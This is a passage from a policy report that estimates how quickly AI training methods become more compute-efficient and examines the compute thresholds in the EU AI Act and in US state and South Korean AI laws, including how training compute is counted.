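Here Y is the year, Y0 the reference year and r the growth rate. The same adjustment applies to the training data. When fitted to models from 2012 to 2023, the formula implies that the compute needed for a given loss fell threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold over the period. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year from this work. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 64 with updated data.

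The formula assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given time, which is false. If developers with the best methods also tend to have the most compute, the regression can't cleanly separate the effects of better methods from those of more compute. The Epoch AI essay, whose author worked on the 2024 study, cites a critic's argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

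Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, study 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They split each model's odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, into four parts: compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's own technique and a remainder specific to the model. Ten times the compute multiplies the odds by 2.2. Shared progress between the first and last periods raised the odds as much as 7.5 times the compute would have. Those periods are about 20 months apart, so shared progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by about 3.4 each year.

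Differences between developers were larger. Small developers would have needed 61 times as much compute as Microsoft to get the same results, but only 2.3 times as much as DeepSeek. Even after accounting for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. A regulator who knows only a model's compute and release date can therefore estimate its capability only very roughly.

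The study's abstract attributes 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier to compute, but that share depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of GPT-4.5's compute. In the main comparison, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the score rises from 30 to 85 percent and compute rises about 5,000-fold. Compute explains more than the entire gain, which leaves a large negative remainder for GPT-4.5. The comparison uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, 60 times Epoch AI's 6.4 × 10^25. With Epoch AI's figure and the same regression slope, compute explains about 60 percent of the gain, shared progress and OpenAI's own technique explain the rest, and the negative remainder disappears. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the models whose compute came from that outside source, and compute remained the largest driver. The finding that compute matters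 most is therefore safer to rely on than the 80 to 90 percent figure.

The 7.5-fold figure is also fragile. The published coefficients imply that all of the shared progress had happened by the middle period. Restricting the sample to ten major developers lowers the factor to 2.2. Splitting those developers' models by compute gives 1.7 for the half that used less and 51 for the half that used more. The samples are small and the error ranges are wide, but the gap is a first hint that better methods may help large runs more.

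### Several sizes of the same model

Developers often release one design in several sizes, trained with the same methods on similar data. The differences between those models show what compute does by itself. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this to separate the two unknowns. They joined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and fitted

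capability = k ln(C) + q

The estimates of k, the capability gained per unit increase in the natural log of compute, come from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four sizes in each. Knowing k makes it possible to calculate q, the quality of the methods, for every other model. Among frontier models, q rose by 0.297 a year. At the average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

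The range runs from 1 to 50, mainly because the three families give different values of k. The central estimate is fivefold for the first family, fourfold for the second and twentyfold for Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. If compute grows fivefold a year, their average k implies that about half of recent progress came from compute, which is close to the third row of the first table.

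A personal blog post, *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, similarly used eight Llama 3 models to predict how much GPT-4.5 should have gained over GPT-4. It assumed that GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, and GPT-4.5 matched or beat the prediction. If the increase was only threefold, as Epoch AI's inventory implies, GPT-4.5 did better than would be expected from compute alone.

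Both calculations assume that k is the same for old and new methods, which means better methods would add the same number of points at 10^21 FLOP as at 10^25 FLOP. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test this assumption.

### Removing one innovation at a time

Ablation experiments can directly test how much compute a more efficient method saves. Researchers undo one improvement, retrain the model and measure how much extra compute it needs to reach the same loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports ablations on small transformers, the design behind most current language models. Most individual improvements saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced. The measured combined gain was only 7.9-fold, so multiplying published gains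 can overstate progress. Including estimates from other studies for better data, tokenizers and models that use only part of their parameters on each token brings the total to 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

The missing factor seems to come from scale. If the removable loss falls with compute C as C^(−u) under the old design and as C^(−v) under the new one, the factor by which switching reduces the compute needed grows as C^(v/u − 1). When u equals v, that factor is the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs, and their figures imply that the factor a little more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, switching to transformers reduces the compute needed 352-fold. Dividing compute between model size and data as Hoffmann recommended, rather than as Kaplan did, gives a further 3.7-fold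 reduction. Everything else gives another 2.6-fold, for a combined reduction of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP, all progress since 2012 may have reduced the compute needed only twentyfold.

The measured rate of efficiency improvement depends on the baseline. Successive modern transformers become 63 percent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, simply because developers make them larger, but they don't improve at all relative to earlier transformers of the same basic design.

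The result depends on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stayed under 10^17 FLOP. Epoch AI also doubts that scale explains everything, since capabilities kept improving over a year in which training compute barely grew. Still, if much of the measured efficiency gain appears only in large runs, a limit on compute would also limit efficiency, and small developers would gain less from better methods than the headline rates suggest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point about economic models that treat compute and efficiency as interchangeable, and calls for estimates at several scales.

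Better data may account for much of the progress that added compute doesn't explain. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading label for it. Patel and Han tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by combining model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with datasets released between 2019 and 2025. On what they call a naive interpretation, better data engineering produced most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. Training data can also raise a score by resembling the test, and ordinary efficiency estimates don't detect this.

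### What the estimates imply over three years

The table gives the yearly fall in training compute needed for a fixed level of performance.

| Source | Method | Yearly fall | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | ablations, extrapolated | 2.1-fold | none given |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | regression, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Mertens and colleagues | regression, 2022–2025 | about 3.4-fold | about 1.4 to 11 across subsamples |
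| Ho and colleagues | joined benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | judgement, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | least compute at a fixed score | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 around its forecast of 20 |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates, all with halving times of six to eight months, but they measure different things. One comes from pre-training, one from prices, and one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

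Small differences in the yearly rate become very large over three years. The next table uses Clark's figure of 3.5 million H100 chip-hours for 10^25 FLOP.

| Yearly rate | Multiple after three years | Compute that then matches 10^25 FLOP today | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 27 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 130,000 |
| 6-fold | 216 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 16,000 |
| 16-fold | about 4,100 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 850 |
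| 60-fold | 216,000 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 16 |

If efficiency improved 60-fold a year for three years, a single chip could then reproduce today's 10^25-FLOP model in less than a day, which is a good reason not to extend that rate so far. An annual multiple can also describe either progress at the frontier or how quickly followers catch up. At a frontier rate of threefold a year, a 10^25 run in three years should perform like a 2.7 × 10^26 run today. We can't use a catch-up rate of 16-fold a year to predict that it will perform like a 4.1 × 10^28 run, because followers can copy only what a leader has already achieved. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3- to 60-fold without making this distinction. Three- to tenfold a year seems the most defensible range for frontier models, and catch-up is probably faster.

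### GPT-5 and open-weight models as natural tests

GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 and very likely used less training compute, so comparing the two comes close to the comparison that the regressions lack. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. At their average k, closing that gap with GPT-4.5's methods would have taken about 28 times the compute.

Epoch AI attributes the gain mainly to post-training for reasoning, which lets a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a developer using the old methods spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the developer gets the same result with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken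 more data, experiments and time than competition allowed.

GPT-5 shows that capability can rise while the compute of the final training run falls, but it is weaker evidence that capability can rise without more compute of any kind. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and GPT-5 can also use compute to reason at length before it answers.

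Comparing OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 covers a longer period. According to Epoch AI, the two models took about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b did much better on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. Comparing gpt-oss-20b with the trend for OpenAI's non-reasoning models implies an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, offer another way to estimate efficiency gains, based on how long they take to match closed models. If an open model matches a closed one t years later using f times less compute, the implied yearly gain is f^(1/t). DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65 points on Artificial Analysis' index with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, 82 days after Grok 4 reached that score with about 130 times as much compute. The formula gives a gain of about two billion-fold a year. As with Grok 3, the first model to reach the score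 used far more compute than it needed.

A short lag shows that a capability won't stay for long with the companies that can afford the largest runs, but it doesn't show why. DeepSeek also came close to OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute, and Epoch AI suspects that both general progress and training on other models' outputs played a part. Comparing several leading models over several years is a much safer way to estimate efficiency than comparing one follower with one leader.

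### Falling prices and more expensive frontier models

Prices provide evidence that doesn't require knowing anyone's training compute. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of running a benchmark at a fixed level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, much slower than the fall on ARC-AGI-1. They then looked only at open models, to remove the effect of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about threefold a year from better methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the fall from better methods at 3.22-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

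The price of running the newest frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of matching the previous year's performance fell sharply. Frontier prices rose because the models grew larger and reasoned for longer, so part of the performance gain at the frontier came from using more compute per task.

Raw price declines are much steeper, from 9- to 900-fold a year in data that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites. Many of these figures are prices per token, but newer models use more tokens. If the price per token falls 40-fold and a model uses five times as many tokens, the price of the task falls only eightfold. Developers can also use more compute in training to make a model cheaper to run, for instance by training a small model for longer than Hoffmann's rule recommends. The same paper estimates that saving one order of magnitude of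 compute at inference takes one to two orders of magnitude more in training. Some of the fall in prices is therefore due to added training compute.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) has a much larger record of 21,024 prices for 3,208 models between February 2024 and August 2026. It multiplies each model's price by the number of output tokens it needs for a fixed set of tests, which corrects for longer answers. However, the token counts date from July or August 2026, and 66 percent of the per-task observations combine an earlier price with one of these counts. If a provider had changed how long a model reasons, the earlier per-task prices would be wrong.

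### What can pass for efficiency

Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, can look like a large efficiency gain because estimates usually count only the smaller model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. The gain is real for anyone who already has the teacher. But as Epoch AI notes, a developer whose largest model used 10^25 FLOP can't use distillation to exceed that model's capabilities with another 10^25 FLOP.

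Distillation affects published results. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the compute that major developers needed to score 15 percent on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold. The last model in that decline is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and training the result on the larger model's outputs. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, but developers often don't disclose which models are distilled.

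Leaked test questions can also make methods look more efficient than they are. A model that would score 50 percent on unseen questions scores 55 percent if it has memorised the answers to a tenth of the test. If a tenfold increase in compute adds ten points, the extra five look like a 3.2-fold gain in efficiency, or about a year's progress at the 2024 study's rate. The error grows with time because old tests are more likely to appear in newer models' training data. The commenter on MIRI's post listed contamination among the reasons for doubt but thought it was probably a minor factor.

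Developers can also tune a model to a type of test without seeing the answers. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their regression on difficult mathematics problems, the gain from shared progress rose from 7.5- to 11-fold, and the gap between the most and least efficient models rose from 41- to 186-fold. They suspect that some developers had targeted mathematics. MIRI says its index probably favours recent models because it includes tasks with software tools, and two years earlier almost nobody trained models for such tasks. Epoch AI thinks tuning justifies only slightly lower estimates, since models apply some of what they learn to other tasks.

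Longer reasoning can also replace training compute. MIRI checked its result on two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, beat it with about a tenth of the training compute. But it also reasoned at length, and the extra tokens made it more expensive to run.

### A test with four training runs

The clearest evidence would come from training models with both the old and new methods at each of two or more levels of compute. In this invented example, all four models use the same inference compute per task and are scored on the same unseen test.

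| | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Old methods | 40% | 50% |
| New methods | 45% | 60% |

With the old methods, increasing compute from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP raises the score from 40 to 50 percent. At 10^23 FLOP, the new methods add five points, which the old ones could have gained with 3.2 times the compute. At 10^24, they add ten points, equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. The improvement at 10^23 took no extra compute, but much of the improvement at 10^24 depends on the larger run. If the new methods had scored 55 percent at 10^24, the efficiency gain would have been the same at both scales.

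The compute totals should include any teacher model and the generation of synthetic data. The gain should also appear on several kinds of test, particularly ones the developer had no reason to train for. A model that passes these checks performs better for its compute, even if its developer spent heavily on experiments to find the methods.

Developers already have reasons to run such comparisons. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." The largest runs published by Gundlach and colleagues used about 10^18 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the EU's threshold of 10^25. A regulator who wants to know how efficiency changes near that threshold will probably have to ask the companies for their results.

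## Which compute thresholds are in law, why they were chosen and how compute is counted

The main compute thresholds in AI law are 10^25 FLOP, used by the European Union, and 10^26 FLOP, used by California, New York and Illinois. The second is ten times the first, or one tenfold step on a logarithmic axis. If methods improve three- to 16-fold a year, that tenfold increase in compute adds about 7 to 12 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, equivalent to six to ten months of recent frontier progress.

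| Law | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than 10^25 FLOP | duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | more than 10^26 operations | revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | more than 10^26 operations | in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | more than 10^26 operations | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | more than 10^26 operations | takes effect on 1 January 2027, main duties from 2028 |
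| South Korea AI Basic Act | at least 10^26 FLOP in the draft decree | in force since January 2026, but accounts of the final decree conflict |

### Europe's presumption at 10^25

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and therefore to belong in this category. The European Commission bases its enforcement on its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how it applies the rule. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

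A provider has to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may use benchmark scores or forecasts to argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. Safeguards that reduce the risk do not qualify a model for exemption. Because the act compares each model with the most advanced ones, which improve over time, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a better case for exemption in 2026 than it would have had in 2023.

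The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as part of the category if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

In its guidelines, the European Commission adds a lower threshold that is not in the act. It treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is only an indicator, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from some of the documentation duties.

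In the Commission's view, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. Llama 3.1-405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the limit for modifying it is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold. That comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other model.

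The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the one-third limit. Heim and Koessler (2024) report in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* that fine-tuning usually takes around 1 percent of the compute used for pre-training. The largest share they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14 percent. They also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The one-third rule will therefore miss most modifications that add a lot of capability with little compute.

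### The American 10^26

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023. Companies had to tell the government about training runs above it, report how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model cause harm. Clark notes that the order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and state legislatures have since taken up the 10^26 threshold.

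California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Every developer of such a model must publish basic information when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments for each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

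Only these large developers face the act's penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A start-up could spend $100 million of investors' money on one training run and remain in the lighter tier until its sales grew. A company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model on a small budget seems to fall outside the act, because the act defines a frontier developer as one that has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model.

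The New York State Senate's original bill for the RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the compute cost over $100 million. It also covered models distilled from such a model, whatever their own training compute. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

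The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amendments, drops both the cost condition and the clause on distilled models. Its definition of a frontier model and its $500 million tier are nearly identical to California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, rather than California's 15 days, and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Accredited universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, still list the $100 million condition when comparing the state laws, so such summaries are worth checking against the amended text.

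The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, uses the same threshold and revenue tier. It goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish the audit report with appropriate redactions. Levi and colleagues explain that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and risk-management plans become mandatory a year later.

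Congress could replace all three laws. The law firm Shumaker describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 that would set a uniform national standard with duties based on the developer's size. SB 53 already does not apply where it conflicts with federal law that takes precedence.

### South Korea's uncertain number

Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes a draft decree that classes AI systems with cumulative training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP as "high-performance AI" and imposes safety duties on them. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the act and its decree took effect on 22 January 2026.

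It is less certain that the final decree still contains the number. Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, reported that the science ministry would finalise the decree largely as drafted, while temporarily suspending fines. But Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* reports that the signed version left out the drafted provisions on safety, transparency and enforcement. That is hard to reconcile with an account by the law firm Shin & Kim, which cites Article 23 of the decree as the source of transparency duties now in force.

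In August 2026 the software industry group BSA asked the ministry to postpone a draft notice on how companies should meet the act's safety duty until a wider revision of the act was finished (*「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서*, 2026). The duty exists, and its threshold is probably 10^26, but the rules for compliance were still unsettled that month.

### Why lawmakers chose these amounts

Official documents explain why compute was chosen as a measure much better than why the thresholds were set at 10^25 or 10^26. Only the EU's threshold of 10^23 FLOP has a published calculation behind it. A recital of the AI Act suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. The European Commission estimated the training compute of eight models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters and got between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It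 had proposed a different threshold during the public consultation, but changed it after deciding that some of its earlier examples were unrepresentative. Academic and nonprofit groups had trained those models purely for research.

The guidelines contain no similar calculation for 10^25. They refer only to the recital that calls cumulative compute a relevant metric for identifying high-impact capabilities. The California Legislature said it aimed to track the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it, but gave no reason for choosing 10^26.

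GPT-4's training compute may explain the choice of the two thresholds. GPT-4 was the leading model when the executive order came out, and its training used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^25 would cover it, while a threshold of 10^26 would cover only larger future models. This explanation fits the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, but it is an inference, and the estimate for GPT-4 is uncertain.

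The later American laws probably took their number from the executive order, and New York and Illinois also repeat California's definition almost word for word. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that 10^26 is a good choice, since it may reflect one decision made in 2023 rather than several independent ones. Using the same number does help developers, who need only one count for all three states.

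In 2024, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated what training runs at the thresholds would cost. At $2 per H100-hour, his chip-time figures give $6.9 million for 10^25 FLOP and $69 million for 10^26. He added 50 percent for bugs and failed runs, for totals of $10.4 million and $104 million. On older A100 chips, at 80 cents an hour and 60 percent utilization, a 10^26 run would cost $119 million before adding that 50 percent.

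Clark predicted from these costs that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it expected. Few companies had spent $100 million on a single run, but many had spent over $10 million. Epoch AI's inventory supports his prediction about systems, since it listed 33 models above 10^25 by about mid-2025, but it doesn't show how many the EU had expected.

By removing the original cost condition, New York's legislature kept the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. If the price of compute falls by a factor of 1.4 a year, a training run that cost $104 million in 2024 will cost about $38 million in 2027. The cost condition would then have excluded models trained with less than about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the effective threshold would have kept rising as prices fell.

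### Heim and Koessler's case for thresholds

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is currently the best measure for deciding which general-purpose models need closer scrutiny. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Developers can easily calculate a model's training compute and can estimate it before training starts. Cloud companies could confirm the figure from their records without learning trade secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also keeps small developers from being covered.

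They would use a compute threshold to trigger notification and testing, then use the test results, not compute, to decide which safety measures a model ultimately needs. Any precautions imposed earlier should be removable if they turn out to be unnecessary. Capability tests and risk estimates are better guides to danger than compute, but they are harder to carry out and usually have to wait for a trained model.

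In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), AI researcher Sara Hooker questions whether compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept that these are real challenges, but reply that she overlooks how thresholds can serve as a first filter and misdescribes the regulations that use them.

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group prepared for the state's governor, recommends using compute at most as a first filter. This is close to Heim and Koessler's recommendation. SB 53 partly follows this approach by combining compute with revenue and leaving large developers to define which capabilities would be dangerous.

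### How the arguments fare against the evidence

Hooker's doubt about compute as a proxy is well founded for individual models, given the 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp matched Grok 4's index score with less than a hundredth of the compute. It falls below every threshold meant for the most capable models, while GPT-4, a far weaker model, exceeds the EU's.

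Across many models, though, compute is still informative, and Mertens and colleagues found it to be the largest driver of performance at the frontier. A regulator choosing 20 of several hundred models to examine would do much better by ranking them by compute than by choosing at random.

Heim and Koessler expect better methods to gradually weaken the link between compute and risk. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that required 10^26 FLOP when Hochul signed the RAISE Act will require less than 2 × 10^25 when the act takes effect about a year later. If it improves threefold, the capability will require a little over 3 × 10^25. Both totals are well below the threshold, so the change is fast compared with the time it takes to pass and apply a law.

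Hooker's objection applies more strongly to the state laws than to the EU's, because the laws have different purposes. The EU's test compares a model with the most advanced models, which also benefit from better methods. The state laws address a fixed level of harm, such as a weapon or cyberattack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A model that can help cause such harm is just as dangerous if it took a tenth of the compute to train.

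Heim and Koessler point out that a developer who cuts compute to stay below a threshold usually ends up with a weaker model, which makes thresholds harder to evade. But the loss is small for a run just above the threshold. If scores rise ten points with each tenfold increase in compute, halving a run lowers the score by only about three points, and halving a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP is enough to avoid the state laws.

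Outside verification is also difficult. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used for GPT-4.5 and the one that Mertens and colleagues used differ by a factor of 60, because both were made without the developer's records. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but not necessarily which of that work went into a particular model. A company that owns its data centres may have no outside provider. Verification is feasible if regulators can inspect records, but much less feasible from public information.

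It is also worse for a filter to miss a dangerous model than to catch a harmless one, because tests can later show that a caught model is harmless, but nobody is obliged to test a missed one. The Commission can correct a miss by designating the model. SB 53 has no equivalent power, although the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that this might require new legislation. The first-filter argument is therefore stronger for the EU's system than for the states', because only the EU can add a model that the filter missed.

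### Counting from the model's design

The European Commission lets providers choose how to estimate training compute. One of the two common methods it describes is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. This rule, often written as 6ND, gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1-405B.

D is the number of training tokens, counting repeated text each time the model trains on it. One model in the guidelines trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

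The formula applies to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the count has to use only those active parameters. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, but counting all the parameters would give 9 × 10^25, which is above it. The formula also leaves out the computation that relates each token to the rest of the text, which is negligible for large models unless the passages are very long.

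### Counting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies chip-hours by peak speed and utilization. The guidelines use 989 trillion FLOP/s as the peak speed of an H100. At 40 percent utilization, the total for Llama 3.1-405B corresponds to about 27 million chip-hours. Someone who knew only the chip-hours would have to guess the utilization. A guess of 30 percent would give 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and 50 percent would give 4.7 × 10^25. The two methods should therefore agree to within a factor of two for an ordinary run, if the chip-hours and peak speed are right.

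The peak speed is easy to get wrong. Clark notes that the H100's datasheet lists 3,958 trillion FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers, but that figure assumes a shortcut for skipping zeros that training generally can't use. The usable 8-bit speed is half as high, and the guidelines' 989 trillion, which is for 16-bit numbers, is a quarter of the datasheet's figure. Using the datasheet's figure for a 16-bit training run would therefore overstate the compute fourfold.

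One of the European Commission's examples shows how much the methods can differ. A language model with a billion parameters used 370,000 H100 hours, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP by assuming 50 percent utilization. By the 6ND rule, that much compute would require about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as any other language model on the list. Either the real utilization was much lower or the hours included work that the formula leaves out. Comparing the two counts when both are available is an easy way to catch such errors.

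The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30 percent, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used slightly more than 10^25. Heim and Koessler consider the exact method unimportant because training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30 percent error equals a little over two months of growth. An error of that size is tolerable on a trend chart, but it can determine whether a developer has legal duties.

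The EU's guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so developers can't lower the count by using a less precise number format. The American laws count integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so developers can't avoid them by training with integers. The EU's act refers only to floating-point operations, which could leave room for a dispute if training with integers became common.

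### What counts as cumulative compute

The EU's threshold applies to the cumulative compute used for training. Under Recital 111, this includes compute used for anything done to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The European Commission asks providers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions. For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, it counts only the compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters.

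| Counts towards 10^25 | Need not be counted |
|---|---|
| pre-training and fine-tuning | tests and safety evaluations |
| generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | training a teacher model used for distillation |
| | training reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning |
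| | failed experiments and exploratory research |
| | repeating calculations to save memory |

The last exception affects the hardware method. To save memory, a developer may discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. If it recalculates a full pass through the model, the chips perform about eight FLOP per parameter and token instead of six. An estimate from the chips' measured activity would then exceed the legal count by about a third.

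The rule on discarded samples can change a model's legal status. Suppose a developer trains a 20-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, all written by a 405-billion-parameter teacher. Training takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the text takes two FLOP per teacher parameter for each token, or 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so the total is 9.3 × 10^24, just under the 10^25 threshold. If the developer keeps only one sample in ten, generation takes 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the small model is far above the threshold. If the developer makes all the generated text public, it need not count the compute used to generate it, although the model is the same.

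California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but synthetic data does not appear in its definition. In the example with discarded samples, a literal reading of California's rule gives 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a seventieth of the EU's total. A developer can't assume that one count is valid in both places, and a chart that combines compute figures from both kinds of filing would mix two different quantities.

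Heim and Koessler opposed counting any compute beyond pre-training. They argued that the known scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning uses too little compute to matter, and that developers repeat it too often to keep measuring. The second argument is weaker now. Post-training took an estimated 20 percent of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, and if it ever equalled pre-training, leaving it out would halve the count. The first argument still partly holds. Adding the two together treats a FLOP of reinforcement learning as equal to a FLOP of pre-training, and the evidence suggests that they add different amounts of capability.

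The practical objection is also weaker for a model's own developer, who has the records, than for the many companies that fine-tune the model afterwards. Under the Commission's one-third rule, most of those companies don't need a precise count. The original provider must keep track of its total throughout the model's life. If pre-training takes 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and later reinforcement learning adds a quarter of that, the total reaches 1.06 × 10^25, and the provider must notify the Commission even though the original run stayed below the threshold. Compute used when users run the finished model does not count towards any of these thresholds.

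## How inference compute changes what a training threshold captures

Compute used to run a finished model counts towards no threshold, but it can raise the model's score as much as a larger training run would. If both kinds of compute have logarithmic returns, then

score = a + b log10(C) + c log10(I)

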